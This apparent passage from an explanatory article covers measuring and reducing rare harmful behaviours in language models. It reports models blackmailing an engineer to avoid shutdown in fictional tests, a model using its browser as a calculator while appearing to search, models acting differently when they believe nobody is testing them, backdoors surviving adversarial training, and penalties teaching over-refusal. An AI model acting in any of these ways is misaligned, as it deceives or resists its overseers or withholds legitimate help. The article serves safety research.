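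This means that the effect of a rare example depends on what the common examples rule out. It is consistent with the gradient account, since the clean examples supply gradients too. Some minimum number of rare examples was still necessary, however much clean data the researchers added.

### Neglected or rewarded?

A harmful behaviour in a finished model may have survived because training neglected it or because training rewarded it. The two explanations make different predictions:

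| Test | Neglected behaviour | Rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer on the same data | Fades slowly or stays the same | Becomes more common |
| Repeat training with new random seeds | Varies between runs | Tends to appear in most runs |
| Include more inputs where it could appear | Fades faster | Grows faster |
| Optimise harder for the reward | Does not benefit | Becomes more common |

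Comparing seeds is the least reliable of these tests. The sentence-pair experiments with BERT showed that fine-tuned models with equal scores can differ greatly between seeds, but models rewarded for a rare action can also differ greatly. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, some runs learned the rewarded action and others never did. Gradient noise can also push many runs towards the same unrewarded behaviour.

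The exposure test also requires a careful choice of inputs. Tülu 3 denied more true claims as the number of false claims in its training data rose, although no example rewarded denying a true claim. The habit had spread from the false claims to similar inputs, much as harm spreads in emergent misalignment, and adding true claims reduced the error. A test that counted the false claims as exposure could mistake these denials for rewarded behaviour.

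A more direct test takes responses to the same prompt and compares the rewards for those that show the behaviour with the rewards for those that don't. If responses with the behaviour score higher on average, the reward favours it. If the scores are equal, a change elsewhere in the data may still be causing the behaviour.

### Blackmail by Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude 4 did this because safety training had rewarded the behaviour, because other training had spread it, or because safety training had failed to cover situations like these. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted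 of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas in the tests it could use tools to act.

The exposure test supports this. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some safety-training environments, behaviour on the tests improved faster, although the model never needed the tools. Misalignment also declined during reinforcement learning, even in a model without other improvements. This is good evidence that safety training did not reward blackmail, but weaker evidence about the rest of training, because those runs used only environments that targeted harmlessness.

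Even when a behaviour survives because training neglected it, more exposure may not remove it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The first set of answers may have had little effect because the model could already produce them, so it had little to learn. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked just as well as the improved answers and took far less text, even though the conversations looked quite different from the tests.

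Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover only some situations, and Anthropic has since found AI agents taking other harmful actions in simulated deployments.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A harmless habit of OpenAI's models gives the opposite result. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. These figures alone would be consistent with training having neglected the habit because few users chose that personality.

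OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses that contained them. Mentions also grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward encouraged them. They grew by nearly the same proportion when the prompt did not ask for a nerdy style, so a reward applied only to prompts that asked for that style had changed behaviour on other prompts too. Some of these responses then entered the data for supervised training, which could reinforce the habit further.

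More of the same training would have made the habit of mentioning goblins worse. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

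## Measuring rare behaviours and strengthening the pressure against them

A developer who runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful answer can't conclude that the model never gives one. If a behaviour occurs with probability r per trial, the chance that it appears in none of n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. That chance stays above 5 per cent while r is below about 3/n, so 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are, since 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

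If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A refusal gives more information if we know how close the model came to complying. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast failures. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability q, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln q for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values of q and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

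In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Highest q expected | −ln q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

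Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and grading whole answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 per cent of cases.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers adapt. The forecasts also depend on some test queries coming close to producing the behaviour. A behaviour tied to a planted cue may have a q close to one when the cue is present and close to zero otherwise, in which case ordinary queries would not reveal the risk.

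### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a very small q by plain sampling takes a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get past their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

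To reduce the cost, they built a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity. The vector is the average difference in activity between unsafe and safe examples. They sampled k answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the fact that it produces harmful answers too often:

estimated q = (1/k) × sum of P_model(x) / P_unsafe(x) over the harmful answers x

Importance sampling estimates how often the real model gives a harmful answer by sampling from an unsafe model that gives it more often, then weighting each occurrence by the ratio of the answer's probabilities in the two models. Suppose there is only one harmful answer, with probability 0.0001 in the real model and 0.2 in the unsafe one. Then 500 samples from the unsafe model contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the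 correct 0.0001. With 500 samples from the real model, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling does. But if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the real model gives, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions and answers.

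It also relies on an AI judge, whose false alarms matter more as the true rate of harmful behaviour falls. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, and one in 10,000 answers is actually harmful, about ten out of eleven flagged answers are false alarms.

A low rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request is weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings. The researchers asked another model to rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst rephrasing.

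### Estimating risk over many inputs

A harmful behaviour may also be rare because few inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in transformers with one to four layers. They tested methods for estimating the probability that a particular token is the model's top prediction on a random input. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion inputs of each type, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

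Importance sampling, which worked best, used gradients to find inputs that made the event more likely, then corrected the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation splits the model's final internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so n inputs give n² artificial combinations. This method was less accurate, but it can estimate the probability of an event without finding an input that causes it.

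Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced RARETRAP, which needs no access to a model's weights. It estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, they measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens.
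2. They varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only variants that also reached 492 tokens. The longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,022 tokens.
3. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last round, about 23 per cent of the answers reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate from 3,700 evaluations is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 2.3 in 10,000. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found fewer than one such answer on average. At high reasoning effort, the estimated chance of at least 20,000 tokens was 3.4 in 10,000.

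These estimates come from artificial prompts, strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second model, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. RARETRAP also requires a score that rises gradually towards the target event. Answer length is such a score, but there may be none for a behaviour that appears only after an exact cue. Eshra and colleagues measured only excessive length and repetition, not harmful content.

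### Simulating a deployment

Developers can get realistic test inputs by reusing old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI replaces the last response in real ChatGPT conversations with one from an unreleased model, then grades the new response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

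OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92 per cent of comparable cases, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

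The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

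Simulated conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost all traditional test cases. Simulated conversations therefore help to detect behaviour that a model shows only when it believes nobody is testing it.

The method cannot measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI puts its limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If 1 per cent of conversations contained nearly all the failures, and researchers could identify those conversations in advance, simulating only those would reveal about 100 times as many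 failures for the same effort.

### More weight for rare inputs

Once developers know about a rare behaviour, they can try to raise any of the three factors in its loss contribution: exposure frequency, the chance of the behaviour, or the extra loss when it occurs. The most direct way to raise exposure is oversampling, which means including more examples of the rare input. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on existing examples by a factor m.

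Either method multiplies the average gradient from the rare input by m. In the running example of SGD, 100,000 steps left 95 per cent of an unwanted component that only a one-in-a-million input corrected. With m = 20, 37 per cent would remain after the same number of steps. If common inputs also favour the behaviour, m may need to be much larger. In the earlier case, where common inputs hold the component in place with a thousandth of the rare input's curvature, m must be 1,000 to move the component halfway to its harmless value.

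Reweighting adds more noise than oversampling with new examples. A weight of m makes each rare example's gradient m times as large, so the variance that these examples cause in the component grows m-fold, whereas oversampling with new examples leaves it unchanged. In the running example, a weight above 2,000 would also make each appearance of the rare input push the component past its best value.

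Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight can improve SGD's progress, but they point out that this changes the training objective. The side effects can be large, as with the small model that learned to delete too much text.

### Why reweighting can wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the class weights affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. Models trained with different class weights agreed on 82 per cent of labels on average, similar to the 78 per cent agreement between models that differed only in their random seed.

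The reason is that a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores more extreme. Suppose that the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by sγ, where γ is the example's distance from the decision boundary and s is the overall scale of the scores. When sγ is large, the loss is about e^(−sγ). With a weight of m it becomes

m · e^(−sγ) = e^(−s(γ − (ln m)/s))

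The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example (ln m)/s closer to the boundary. For m = 256, that distance is 0.55 when s = 10 and 0.055 when s = 100. As training increases s, the effect fades, and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

Duplicating examples does not change where they lie, so the effect of oversampling this way should wear off too. Removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, which suggests that adding varied new examples of a rare input would work better than repeating a few old ones.

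*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the fading effect. A penalty on large model weights preserves some of the influence of reweighting because it limits s, but the result then depends on the penalty's strength as well as on m. Stopping training early also helps. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, the effect of the most extreme importance weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers typically use three or four. Large language models are trained on most of their pre-training text only once and never fit all of it, so the problem is more likely in fine-tuning that repeats a small safety dataset many times.

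### The worst group instead of the average

Another approach divides the training inputs into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = max over groups g of L_g

This gives the worst group full weight, however rare it is. If common inputs have a loss of 0.2 and a one-in-1,000 group has a loss of 2, training focuses only on the rare group until its loss matches that of the common inputs.

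Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 on image and text classifiers. It did little for large networks when used alone, because they fitted every training example and still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points when combined with a much stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping.

Somebody has to define the groups in advance, and each group needs enough examples to measure its loss. A group may also have the highest loss because its examples are hard to predict, not because they are dangerous. If a lethal dose and a safe one give nearly the same loss, this objective will not single out the group that contains them.

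### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and adds them to the training data. If the search finds the right kind of input and developers make it 1 per cent of each batch, its exposure frequency rises from one in a million to one in 100. In the running example, shrinking the unwanted component to 37 per cent of its original size then takes 200 steps instead of 2 million.

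Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 with a classifier meant to detect injuries in story continuations. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards, contractors needed about twice as long to find another failure. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The classifier performed as well as before on ordinary stories, but people could still find injuries it missed.

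Wu and Hilton note that robustness to one search method generally transfers poorly to others. A search can also fail to find a cue, as in *Sleeper Agents*, where planted behaviours survived adversarial training.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for inputs by disturbing the model's internal activity. At each step, it looks for a small disturbance that makes the model behave badly, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it:

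minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, a + d), with |d| ≤ ε

Here a is the internal activity on an ordinary input, d is the disturbance, and ε is the limit on the size of d. A rare cue must also act through the model's internal activity, so if some disturbance within the limit has the same effect, training can correct the response without anyone knowing the cue. In 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the method helped remove planted behaviours in this way.

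If ε is too small, the disturbances may not include the effect of the cue, and if it is too large, the model may learn to resist states that no real input would cause. Finding the disturbances also takes extra computation at every step.

### More frequent bad responses and larger penalties

When a harmful response to a common input is rare, more examples of the input help less than more examples of the response. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.0001 took about 10 million episodes. If a less safe version of the model had instead supplied bad responses in 10 per cent of the relevant episodes throughout training, seven penalties would still have been enough, and they would have taken only about 70,000 episodes.

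This gain disappears if training applies the importance-sampling correction, because each penalty then shrinks as the response becomes rarer in the real model. Without the correction, how well the method works depends on how closely the unsafe version's harmful answers resemble those the real model would give. A related method worked in the toy experiment by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues.

Larger penalties raise the third factor. Under the q² law, a penalty ten times as large reduces the behaviour ten times as fast, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO normally does. But if the grader gives a harmful answer the same score as a safe one, there is no penalty to enlarge. A large penalty for harm can also teach a model to refuse legitimate requests, since refusing is a safe way to avoid the penalty.

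### Longer training, larger batches or a lower learning rate

Developers can also change the training run itself. The rarest input whose component a run can correct depends on two limits:

time limit: p ≈ 1/(ηhT)

noise limit: p ≈ ησ²/(2Bhδ²)

More steps T lower the first, larger batches B lower the second, and a lower learning rate η lowers the second but raises the first. The table shows how tenfold changes affect the running example with strong noise (σ² = 1).

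| Change | Time limit | Noise limit | Rarest input corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Ten times as many steps | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Batches ten times as large, same number of steps | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Batches ten times as large, same amount of data | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
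| Ten times as many examples of the rare input | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

Longer training does not help here because noise is a stricter limit than training time. Larger batches help a great deal but require ten times as much data and computation. Oversampling the rare input works as well and requires only collecting the examples, because it strengthens the pressure against the behaviour, on which both limits depend.

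With weak noise (σ² = 0.0001), by contrast, only the time limit matters, so longer training helps, while a lower learning rate, or larger batches on the same data, makes the result ten times worse. To find out which limit applies, developers could train a copy of the model for longer and keep measuring the behaviour. A steady decline would suggest the time limit, and fluctuation around a constant level would suggest noise. A constant level with little fluctuation could mean that common inputs favour the behaviour, in which case neither limit is the main problem.

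### Inputs that nobody can find

Most of these methods work only if the dangerous inputs are known or can be found. Oversampling and reweighting need examples, worst-group training needs labelled groups, and adversarial training needs a successful search. Longer training and larger batches do not require this, but they directly correct a rare behaviour only if its trigger appears in the training data.

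Some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that no feasible search can find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They suggest training a model to lower such an estimate, which might reduce a behaviour without finding any input that triggers it. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but activation extrapolation could offer something new. Wu and Hilton did not test this, and their version of activation extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling.

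Training on the inputs a search finds also makes that search less useful as a test. The measured rate will fall even if similar failures remain among inputs the search misses, so developers need a different search, or fresh data from real use, to check the result.

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how long a deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would adapt as people's queries change, and it could give developers time to act before the first serious failure, if near misses come first.
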